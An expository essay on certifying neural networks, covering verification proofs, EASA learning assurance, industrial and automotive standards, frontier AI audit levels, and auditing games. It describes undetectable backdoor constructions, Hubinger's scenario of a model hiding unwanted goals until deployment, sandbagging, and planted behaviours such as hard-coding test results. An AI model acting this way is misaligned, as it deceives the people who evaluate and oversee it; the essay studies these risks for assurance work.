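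Some explanations may describe nothing the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected their statistics. Several interpretability methods, including some based on causal analysis, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An evaluator could run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and discount any findings that also appear there.

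The most serious gap is in detecting functions that nobody is looking for. At EAL6, a leftover factory command stands out because it matches nothing in the design. Almost nothing in a trained network matches a design description, so a mismatch does not stand out. Even in the sparse model, the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 may be harmless, and an evaluator cannot treat them as suspicious merely because they are unexplained.

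### Proofs about networks

Mathematicians can prove some facts about a network without understanding it. A typical property has the form "for every input in this range, the output satisfies this condition". Consider a network with a single input *x* between 0 and 2 and two neurons:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

Suppose *y* must never be negative. A quick method works out the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so *y* is between −1 and 2. Because this range includes negative values, the verifier splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is active. If *x* ≤ 1, that neuron outputs 0 and *y* = *x*. If *x* ≥ 1, then *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. *y* is not negative in either case, which completes the proof.

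Each neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges before splitting into cases.

The best-known early proofs were for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. Its designers had calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 networks of 300 neurons each to approximate the table. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, for instance that they would not report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft approaching from straight ahead. They also found an input that violated another property. These networks were unusually suitable for proof because they had five numerical inputs and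 a table that served as an exact specification.

The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks in the annual competition for verification tools. The 2026 benchmarks also include VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million weights. A common property to verify is local robustness, which means that no change to a given picture within a set limit alters its classification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still describe network verification as "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The competition allows at most six hours for each benchmark, for example 100 properties at 3.6 minutes each. A certifier could wait longer, but the number of cases to check can grow much faster than the time available.

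These proofs go deeper than those at EAL7 in one respect, since they concern the weights, but they still leave gaps. Many tools model networks in exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 because the earlier tolerance for rounding could make two contradictory answers both count as correct, and they acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network. The competition also doesn't put every proof through a small independent checker like the one for seL4. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, and when tools disagree, they count a property as violated only if a tool produces a valid counterexample.

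The largest language models have roughly 10,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. Faster verification tools might partly make up for that difference, but developers would still struggle to state the property they want to prove. Local robustness covers one picture and those close to it. A chatbot developer would want to prove that the chatbot never helps anyone make a poison, but nobody has a formula that picks out the harmful answers from all possible texts.

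### Backdoors that nobody can find

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a network that approves loans, and the contractor plants a backdoor. Anyone who knows a secret can then change a few details of an application and have it approved. In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, even if it has the weights.

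The simpler construction adds a digital signature check to the network. The network behaves normally unless certain digits in the application form a valid signature on the rest of it. Nobody can feasibly produce such a signature without the contractor's key, so testing from outside won't expose the backdoor. This works for any network, under standard cryptographic assumptions, but an evaluator who examines the weights might notice the added check.

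The stronger construction stays hidden even when evaluators examine the weights, but it applies only to simple networks. In these networks, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output layer's weights. The contractor follows this procedure but secretly draws the random weights so that they follow a pattern along one direction. Shifting an application slightly in that direction changes the decision. Even given all the weights and the training data, no efficient method can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, provided that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. A similar proof for another type of simple network relies on a different assumption.

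The theorem therefore limits even a perfectly skilled evaluator with realistic computing power, but only under these conditions. It does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this way in an ordinary language model, where training changes all the layers. An evaluator could also defeat the stronger construction by supplying the random numbers and repeating the training, which takes little computation for a simple network and an enormous amount for a large one.

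Less carefully hidden backdoors can leave traces. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model with the same neuron before the last stage of training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had planted for the test. The method requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model.

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theoretical result to deep networks that the developer has put through a strong form of obfuscation. A certification scheme could ban such networks or require the unobfuscated originals, as the Common Criteria do for source code. But the developer could also have planted the backdoor in the original, and the evaluator would then have to find it among weights that are hard to read even without obfuscation.

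## Rules for certifying machine learning in aircraft, industry and cars

Manufacturers want to certify small networks without waiting for researchers to explain how large ones work. Standards bodies and regulators are therefore extending the graded safety schemes to learned components. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has developed the most detailed approach, which it calls learning assurance.

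A light aircraft might have a camera in its nose and a neural network that locates the runway's four corners in each picture. Ordinary software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path and shows the pilot. EASA has worked through a similar system with the Swiss company Daedalean.

### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Under DO-178C, engineers refine a requirement such as "find the runway" into low-level requirements and then into code. They might begin with rules about long, bright, parallel edges, but these could miss runways under snow and mistake straight roads for runways. Developers use a neural network because nobody can write these rules well enough. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

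The standard's coverage measures do not help either, because full coverage provides no information about the weights. The program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so processing a single photograph of a cow can execute every statement. The decision that replaces negative totals with zero will also come out both ways many times during that run. It has only one condition, so even the coverage rule for level A is easy to satisfy.

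The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on certifying machine learning in aviation in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), analysed the gaps in existing standards and listed what a new one would have to cover.

### Learning assurance, step by step

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must perform as required, including on new data and in adverse conditions.

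Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data, the training and the trained model, and the second covers the version that will run on the aircraft. The figures in the runway column below are illustrative.

| Step | What the developer must show | Evidence for the runway system |
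|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | The range of every relevant condition, and how the ranges depend on each other | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, 0.5 to 5 km from a paved runway, limits on camera blur and glare |
| Manage the data | Known origin, accurate labels, no corruption, good coverage of the conditions, separate sets for training, validation and testing | Pictures from 200 airports, with corners marked to within two pixels |
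| Train the model | The chosen architecture, learning method and objective, and the results of training | Records that let another engineer follow each choice |
| Verify the model | Performance on the test set, compliance with requirements, stability and robustness | Small corner errors at unfamiliar airports, and acceptable behaviour with a dirty lens |
| Verify the implementation | The same properties on the aircraft's own hardware | Rounding the weights to save memory has not moved the corners too far |

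The operating conditions serve much of the purpose of a specification. According to mefby's summary of EASA's latest draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the regulator calls them a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot trace an output to a rule, but can show that the system produced it under conditions it was built to handle.

This makes gaps in the conditions dangerous. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are none, and suggests dividing the space of conditions into boxes and checking the data in each. Ten conditions split into ten ranges each produce ten billion boxes, and some conditions, such as the type of terrain, have no natural scale to divide. EASA expects experts to review the list of conditions, but if they all forget about solar farms beside runways,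 checking the boxes will not reveal the omission.

The test data must also be independent of the training data. If the developer randomly splits each landing's frames between the two sets, the network can score well by recognising airports it has already seen. EASA expects strict independence at higher levels and may tolerate some shared data at lower ones.

### What test results can establish

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how badly the network might perform on new data. One standard result from learning theory applies to *n* independent pictures. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

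true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √((ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*),

where *H* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. If a network has a million weights with 256 possible values each, ln *H* is about 5.5 million. With a million training pictures and 99% confidence, the square root is 1.67. The formula then says only that the error rate is below 167%, which is useless.

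A separate test set gives a better limit. The network is fixed before the test begins, so *H* = 1, and about 23,000 independent pictures reduce the square root to 0.01. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA's latest draft separates the limit predicted in advance from the one established afterwards. They consider the predicted limits still too loose for large networks.

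Even the better limit is an average over conditions like those in the test set, and it is far from the rates that aviation requires. To show with 99% confidence that dangerous errors occur in no more than one in 100,000 landings, the developer would need about 460,000 independent landings without a dangerous error. Thousands of frames from one landing do not count as thousands of independent trials, because they share the same runway, light and weather.

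### Criticality, authority and the ceiling

The requirements depend on both aviation's usual A-to-E grade, here called the design assurance level (DAL), and the AI level, which measures the system's authority. At AI Level 1 the pilot decides and acts with the system's help. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, but the pilot oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with remote supervision or none.

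EASA's table shows, for each objective, the AI level from which it applies and whether it is optional, required, or required with an independent check at a given DAL. A system's DAL and AI level can differ widely. A runway display that only advises the pilot is at AI Level 1, but it could still be safety-critical if pilots relied on it in fog.

EASA will initially accept no items at DAL A or B in the learned part of a system, because it has little operating experience at these levels and no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the highest level it will accept is DAL D. The runway display might qualify at DAL C if the pilot can always see the runway too. A version that lands the aircraft in fog would not qualify, because its failure could be catastrophic.

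EASA's concept paper also rules out using redundancy to lower the level of an item in the learned part. Christensen and colleagues cite a runway sign classifier as evidence that conventional assurance can work up to DAL C, but its developers, Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues, reached that level in 2023 by combining two different networks, each developed to DAL D. EASA's caution seems justified, since two networks trained on similar pictures may fail together, as separately written programs often do.

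The ceiling may become more flexible. According to mefby, the latest draft would let a system qualify for a DAL one step lower if it makes operations safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This would give credit for the accidents a system prevents, but it would also require less evidence for a network that is allowed to do more.

### What explainability means to EASA

EASA distinguishes explanations for experts from those for pilots. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know how inputs affect outputs and where the model performs badly. Pilots need brief information at the right moment, such as a warning that glare has made the estimated runway position unreliable.

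Neither kind has to describe the network's internal mechanism. A map of which pixels influenced the reported corners might help an engineer discover that the network relies on the approach lights, but it would not explain how the network combines them. EASA aims to open the black box "as much as practicable" and has a separate set of objectives for the risk that remains when developers cannot open it.

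### The state of the rules in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance rather than law. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 to align aviation rules with the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at AI Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars systems from learning in operation. Developers can update a network only through a controlled change.

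Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come. In June, EASA (2026) issued a draft of its next concept paper, adding AI Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

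Manufacturers will probably show compliance through a joint EUROCAE and SAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It follows the W-shaped process and reuses DO-178C where possible, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). In August 2025, a draft was open for comment, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

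The American regulator, the FAA, has published principles instead of a comparable list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those that keep learning in use. It favours starting with low-risk applications and relying on industry standards. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*), but the reviews do not deal specifically with machine learning.

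### Industrial equipment

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 takes a more flexible approach, sorting AI technology into three classes by whether developers can meet existing safety standards.

| Class | Can developers meet existing safety standards? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A small decision tree that engineers can read in full |
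| II | Not completely, but they can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them | A network that stops a press when it sees a hand |
| III | No, and no known set of methods makes up for this | A chatbot that decides when the press is safe to open |

The report separately classifies how the technology is used. The strictest category covers AI that makes decisions within a safety function. Other categories cover AI that helps engineers develop such a function, AI that can affect it indirectly, and AI that cannot affect it at all. For example, a chatbot that only writes the factory's newsletter needs no special safety evidence, even if its technology is in class III.

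This classification is useful because it makes the limits of current methods explicit. A technology can move to a better class when researchers find a way to verify it, even if the technology hasn't changed. But for class II, assessors still have to judge whether the chosen properties and methods are sufficient. The document is also a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

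### Cars

A car's neural network can miss a pedestrian even when no component has failed and the program runs as written. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, so it does not fully cover this hazard. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles.

Developers start from a requirement for the whole car, such as not hitting pedestrians, and derive requirements for the network. These might limit how often it misses someone within 50 metres, and for how many frames in a row. Developers then analyse how the data could cause dangerous errors. If few training pictures show people pushing bicycles, for example, they may need to collect more or restrict where the car drives itself. They combine the results in an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to its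 evidence, and keep checking the argument after the cars are on the road.

An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) does not correspond to an accepted error rate for a neural network, so developers must justify their own limit, and an assessor must decide whether the argument is convincing. Two manufacturers could therefore reach the same ASIL with quite different evidence.

### A conventional monitor around the network

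A common workaround is to have the network do the difficult task and a simple conventional program check its answers. The runway system's monitor could take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and the runway's from a database, then reject any answer that differs by more than 30 metres. If the network mistakes a taxiway 150 metres away for the runway, the monitor will reject the answer. Engineers can develop the monitor to DAL A by the usual methods and argue that it limits the effects of the network's errors.

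EASA's ban on lowering assurance levels applies to items within the learned part, so the wording seems to allow for a monitor outside that part. The applicant would still have to show that the monitor catches every dangerous error, which is often difficult.

The margin in this example is too large for a runway 30 metres wide, because the monitor would accept an error of 25 metres, which puts the aircraft on the grass. With a margin of 5 metres, ordinary errors in satellite navigation could trigger false alarms, which pilots might start to ignore. The monitor and the network may also agree on the wrong position if the developer labelled the training pictures with the same outdated database that the monitor uses.

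Rejecting a network's answer helps only if there is a safe alternative. A pilot at a height of 150 metres can climb away and try again, but a driverless car on a motorway still needs to detect the road. Some tasks also have no simple check. If the network must also report vehicles on the runway, satellite navigation can't verify those reports, and a conventional program that could recognise any vehicle would make the network unnecessary. EASA also wants systems to detect inputs outside their operating conditions. A monitor can easily check altitude, but deciding whether a picture shows unfamiliar terrain may require another network.

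Collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case, because systems like ACAS Xu already have a table of correct advice. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to imitate the tables of two simplified systems, compared every entry, and stored the networks' mistakes in a smaller table called a safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. For the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the networks were right on 97.77% of entries. The networks and safety net together took up 223 MiB, compared with the researchers' reference figure of 4 GiB for the full table.

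The combined system matches the original table at every listed point. Real aircraft usually fly between those points, so developers still need to justify how the system behaves there. The approach also can't guard the runway detector, because no table lists every possible picture with the right answer.

### Whether the rules demand understanding

Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network would remain certifiable, because the safety net corrects all its errors. The evaluator does not need to know how that network works. This is reasonable when someone can check every answer, but no such check exists for most learned components.

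For these, EASA's objectives mainly require evidence about data, process and performance. Developers must also understand the task and the network's operating conditions, and explainability adds some insight into the model. But a developer could probably meet the objectives without knowing what most of the neurons do. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in Halldale's article, where it considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions.

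Examiners license pilots on their training and test results, without examining how their brains work, and a regulator could argue for certifying neural networks the same way. The comparison has some force, but examiners have long experience of how people fail. They can expect a pilot who lands well at twenty airports to recognise a runway at the next. They have much less reason to expect this of a network, which may fail after a change to the image that no pilot would notice.

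The ceiling at DAL C only partly compensates for this. Unlike conventional software at that level, a network has no detailed design to check the code against, so its certificate rests on different evidence.

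## Assurance levels proposed for frontier AI

EASA can limit a runway detector to daylight and paved runways, but nobody can list the conditions under which people will use a general-purpose chatbot. Proposals for the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, therefore rely on other grounds for confidence. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed requiring developers to show that they understand their models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop these systems. Higher AALs mainly make it harder for a company to mislead its auditors, while Hubinger's proposal is closer to the Common Criteria's requirements for a design.

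### Why the audits cover whole companies

Under the AAL proposal, auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with the law, industry standards and its own policies. They would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal is meant for companies that keep their models' weights private and are at most about a year behind the state of the art.

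Suppose such a company claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a poison, and auditors test the chatbot and agree. They may be right about the chatbot and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can arise. For the poison claim, they might look like this:

- The company's own researchers use another version of the model that has no safeguards.
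- An engineer loosens a filter the week after the audit.
- The model refuses a direct request but does the job when another program splits it into harmless-looking steps.
- Thieves copy the weights from a badly guarded server and run the model without the company's filters.

### The four levels

Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
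|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some internals of the key systems, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, the full internal safety arguments, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
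| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The weights of every model, all training data, internal messages about safety, any system or decision they choose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, and the buildings themselves at short notice | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

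At AAL-1, auditors of the poison claim would run their own tests and interview key staff. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that the chatbot can reliably help a poisoner. They would probably notice a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents, but they would miss anything the company had set out to hide.

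AAL-2 auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which could reveal that it had reported only the favourable results. They would check that the model they are testing is the one customers use, and ask staff whether decisions follow the written policy. They could still miss a secret training run.

At AAL-3 the auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power. If its chips can do 100 units of work a month and the known projects used 97, any hidden project has used at most 3. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports.

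AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China, where each side would want proof that the other's companies were complying. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites unannounced, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

### Why the recommendations stop at AAL-2

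Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. Auditors had already carried out a few AAL-1 audits, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of 2026. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. As with the EALs, the extra confidence from a higher level is worth more where a mistaken audit would do more harm.

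In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. With prompt investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. One obstacle is showing that the records auditors receive are complete, which is much harder than checking those records, since an employee can switch off a filter in a moment or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for computing power would limit the size of any hidden project, but only if auditors can trust the records of what each chip did. Methods for proving how a company trained a model are not yet ready for the largest models.

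Secrecy is another problem, because the information that would reassure an outsider is often what a competitor or thief wants. Cryptographic methods can in principle let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but the proofs take too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the company, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

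An audit at these levels has to remain valid while the company keeps changing its systems. A Common Criteria certificate avoids this problem by covering a single version. Under the proposal, AI certificates would lapse automatically after a material change, but there is no agreement on how large a change has to be to count as material.

### What the AALs grade

An AAL indicates how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, which could be that the company's safeguards are very poor. Unlike an EAL on a certificate, it does not mean that the company passed.

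Whereas evaluators at higher EALs examine the design more closely, auditors at higher AALs replace the company's statements with evidence that would be hard to fake, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch lies as well as mistakes.

At AAL-2, auditors may use a model's internals to check whether it is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). AAL-3 calls for comprehensive interpretability research, and AAL-4 for a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance. But the proposal does not specify what an explanation of a model has to cover or how accurate it must be. It also states that an AAL-3 audit could still miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models pursue the intended goals.

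The AALs therefore mostly grade how well auditors can rule out deception by the company. In principle a company could reach AAL-4 even if neither it nor its auditors could explain why its chatbot refuses to help poisoners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Closing that gap is valuable when a company might be hiding a dangerous model, but it doesn't help if the company has misunderstood the model, because the auditors would still know no more than the company does.

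### Hubinger's case for testing the developer's understanding

Hubinger worried that if a model has goals its developer would not want and can tell when it is being evaluated, it has a reason to behave well until it is in use. Testers would have to make their tests indistinguishable from real use. Hubinger thinks the model has the easier task, because it can behave well by default and wait for a sign that no tester could fake. The standard example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers cannot produce these factors, but a model could check any proposed factors with one multiplication.

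Testers can overcome some of this by training the model on the task before they test it. If a model pretends not to know how to make biological weapons, training it on some questions about them should bring out the knowledge it needs for similar ones. The model could prevent this only by interfering with its own training, which Hubinger expected to remain difficult until models were well beyond human ability. The method is weaker when nobody can write example answers and testers can only reward success, because they have nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

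Such training shows what a model can do but not what it would choose to do. If testers train a model to leave its off switch alone and it does so, they learn little about what it would have done without that training. Hubinger concludes that behavioural tests can establish that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but not whether a stronger model would try to cause one.

Hubinger proposed that evaluators assess whether developers understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it. The requirements would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue. He argued that the public would find this reasonable, since other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems that they do not understand.

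### How much understanding would be enough?

The main objection, which Hubinger acknowledges, is that nobody can yet define or measure sufficient understanding. He names the assumption that makes each kind of behavioural test trustworthy, but puts only question marks for evaluations of understanding.

Causal scrubbing, one candidate measure of understanding, replaces activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same. Hubinger points out that an explanation can pass by treating the whole model as relevant to everything. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the equivalent approach would create more work for developers, because they would have to describe in full every module they labelled as enforcing. A measure of understanding would need a similar penalty for uninformative explanations.

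Evaluators could ask developers to predict what a model will do, as OpenAI's researchers did when they used a circuit to predict that their small model would fail on long lists. An accurate prediction is harder to fake than a plausible description. But evaluators can check predictions only in situations they can create, so they would miss a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, which they can't compute.

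A certifier would also have to set a pass mark for the share of prompts a method must explain. Anthropic's tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. It is hard to say whether half, or even 99%, would be enough, because the remaining prompts might include the ones that matter most.

One reader suggested to Hubinger that evaluators could avoid the problem by testing safeguards. The evaluators would train a system to attempt something catastrophic and see whether a separate monitor stops it. This approach, like the conventional monitor around a runway detector, works only for dangers the monitor can recognise.

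### Developers' capability tiers

AI companies already have stricter rules for more capable models, so their tiers may look like the scheme Hubinger wanted. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two tiers, High for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical for models that could create unprecedented ones. High models needed safeguards before release, and Critical models also needed them during development.

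In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of its own scheme to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company tightened security around the weights and added filters against questions about such weapons, and both measures could work without anyone knowing how the model stored its knowledge of chemistry.

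The grade depends on the possible harm, as it does for aviation's software levels. But a higher capability tier requires stronger protection around the model and evidence that the protection works. It doesn't require closer examination of the design or any further explanation of the model from the company.

The tiers also depend on measuring capability correctly. One of Anthropic's thresholds is an early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review in November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold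 for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### Does deeper access find more?

Researchers have studied this with auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams three days with the model that added chocolate to recipes because this supposedly pleased its graders, without telling them what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

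The result is suggestive, but four teams are a small sample. The training data also included documents about the graders' supposed tastes, so the teams could find the answer by searching the text. The game shows that information from inside a company can help, but leaves open whether reading the network's internals does.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set, and counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

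| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that puts the first words of answers in the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| A tool that changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

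The three helpers need no access to the model's internals, and no internal tool did as well overall. The honesty tool made the agent worse because models often admitted to faults they did not have. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

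In one case, a model was biased against AI regulation. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it could see interpretable features from inside the model. But two of the tools that work from outside the model led to 15 successes.

Like the evaluators of Infineon's chips, the agent often had the right evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. An internal tool showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

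Other 2026 work on tools that read a model's internals is also discouraging. *Pando* (2026) tested whether such tools help an agent predict a model's decisions. The researchers trained models to answer yes or no about ten-field records by following hidden rules. The agent saw some of the answers, with or without readings from inside the model, and then predicted new ones. The researchers describe their results as negative and argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. A November review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that auditing agents gain no clear benefit from current tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

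Auditing from outside also has a weakness, since it may work mainly on models that openly reveal the problem. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers trained clinical biases into models and had an agent look for them. The more often a model openly used its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent found the bias without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79). In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that outside access was not enough to identify sandbagging models. Hubinger's argument is about models like these, which successfully hide what auditors are looking for.

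All these experiments use flaws that researchers planted. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results can vary significantly depending on how the flaws were planted, and it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find ones that arise naturally. For now, the best-supported reason to give auditors deeper access is to let them use training data, internal documents and versions of a model without safeguards. Access to the weights may become more valuable as tools improve, but the benchmarks do not yet justify treating it as a sign of a better audit.

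### METR at Anthropic

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

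In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, the company had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Evaluators gained much deeper access that autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators received desks and company equipment at Anthropic's offices, where they investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR also examined internal test results and records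 of staffing and computing power. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The assessment's duration, interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, but its scope was narrower, since METR investigated one question rather than how the company handled all four kinds of risk. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The assessment therefore falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

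The access revealed uncertainty that the public could not have seen in Anthropic's August statement that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two.

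Readers of METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have a similar problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers catch up. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning. Common Criteria laboratories' reports are also confidential, but a certification body reads them in full. Brundage and colleagues recommend a comparable overseer for AI auditors.

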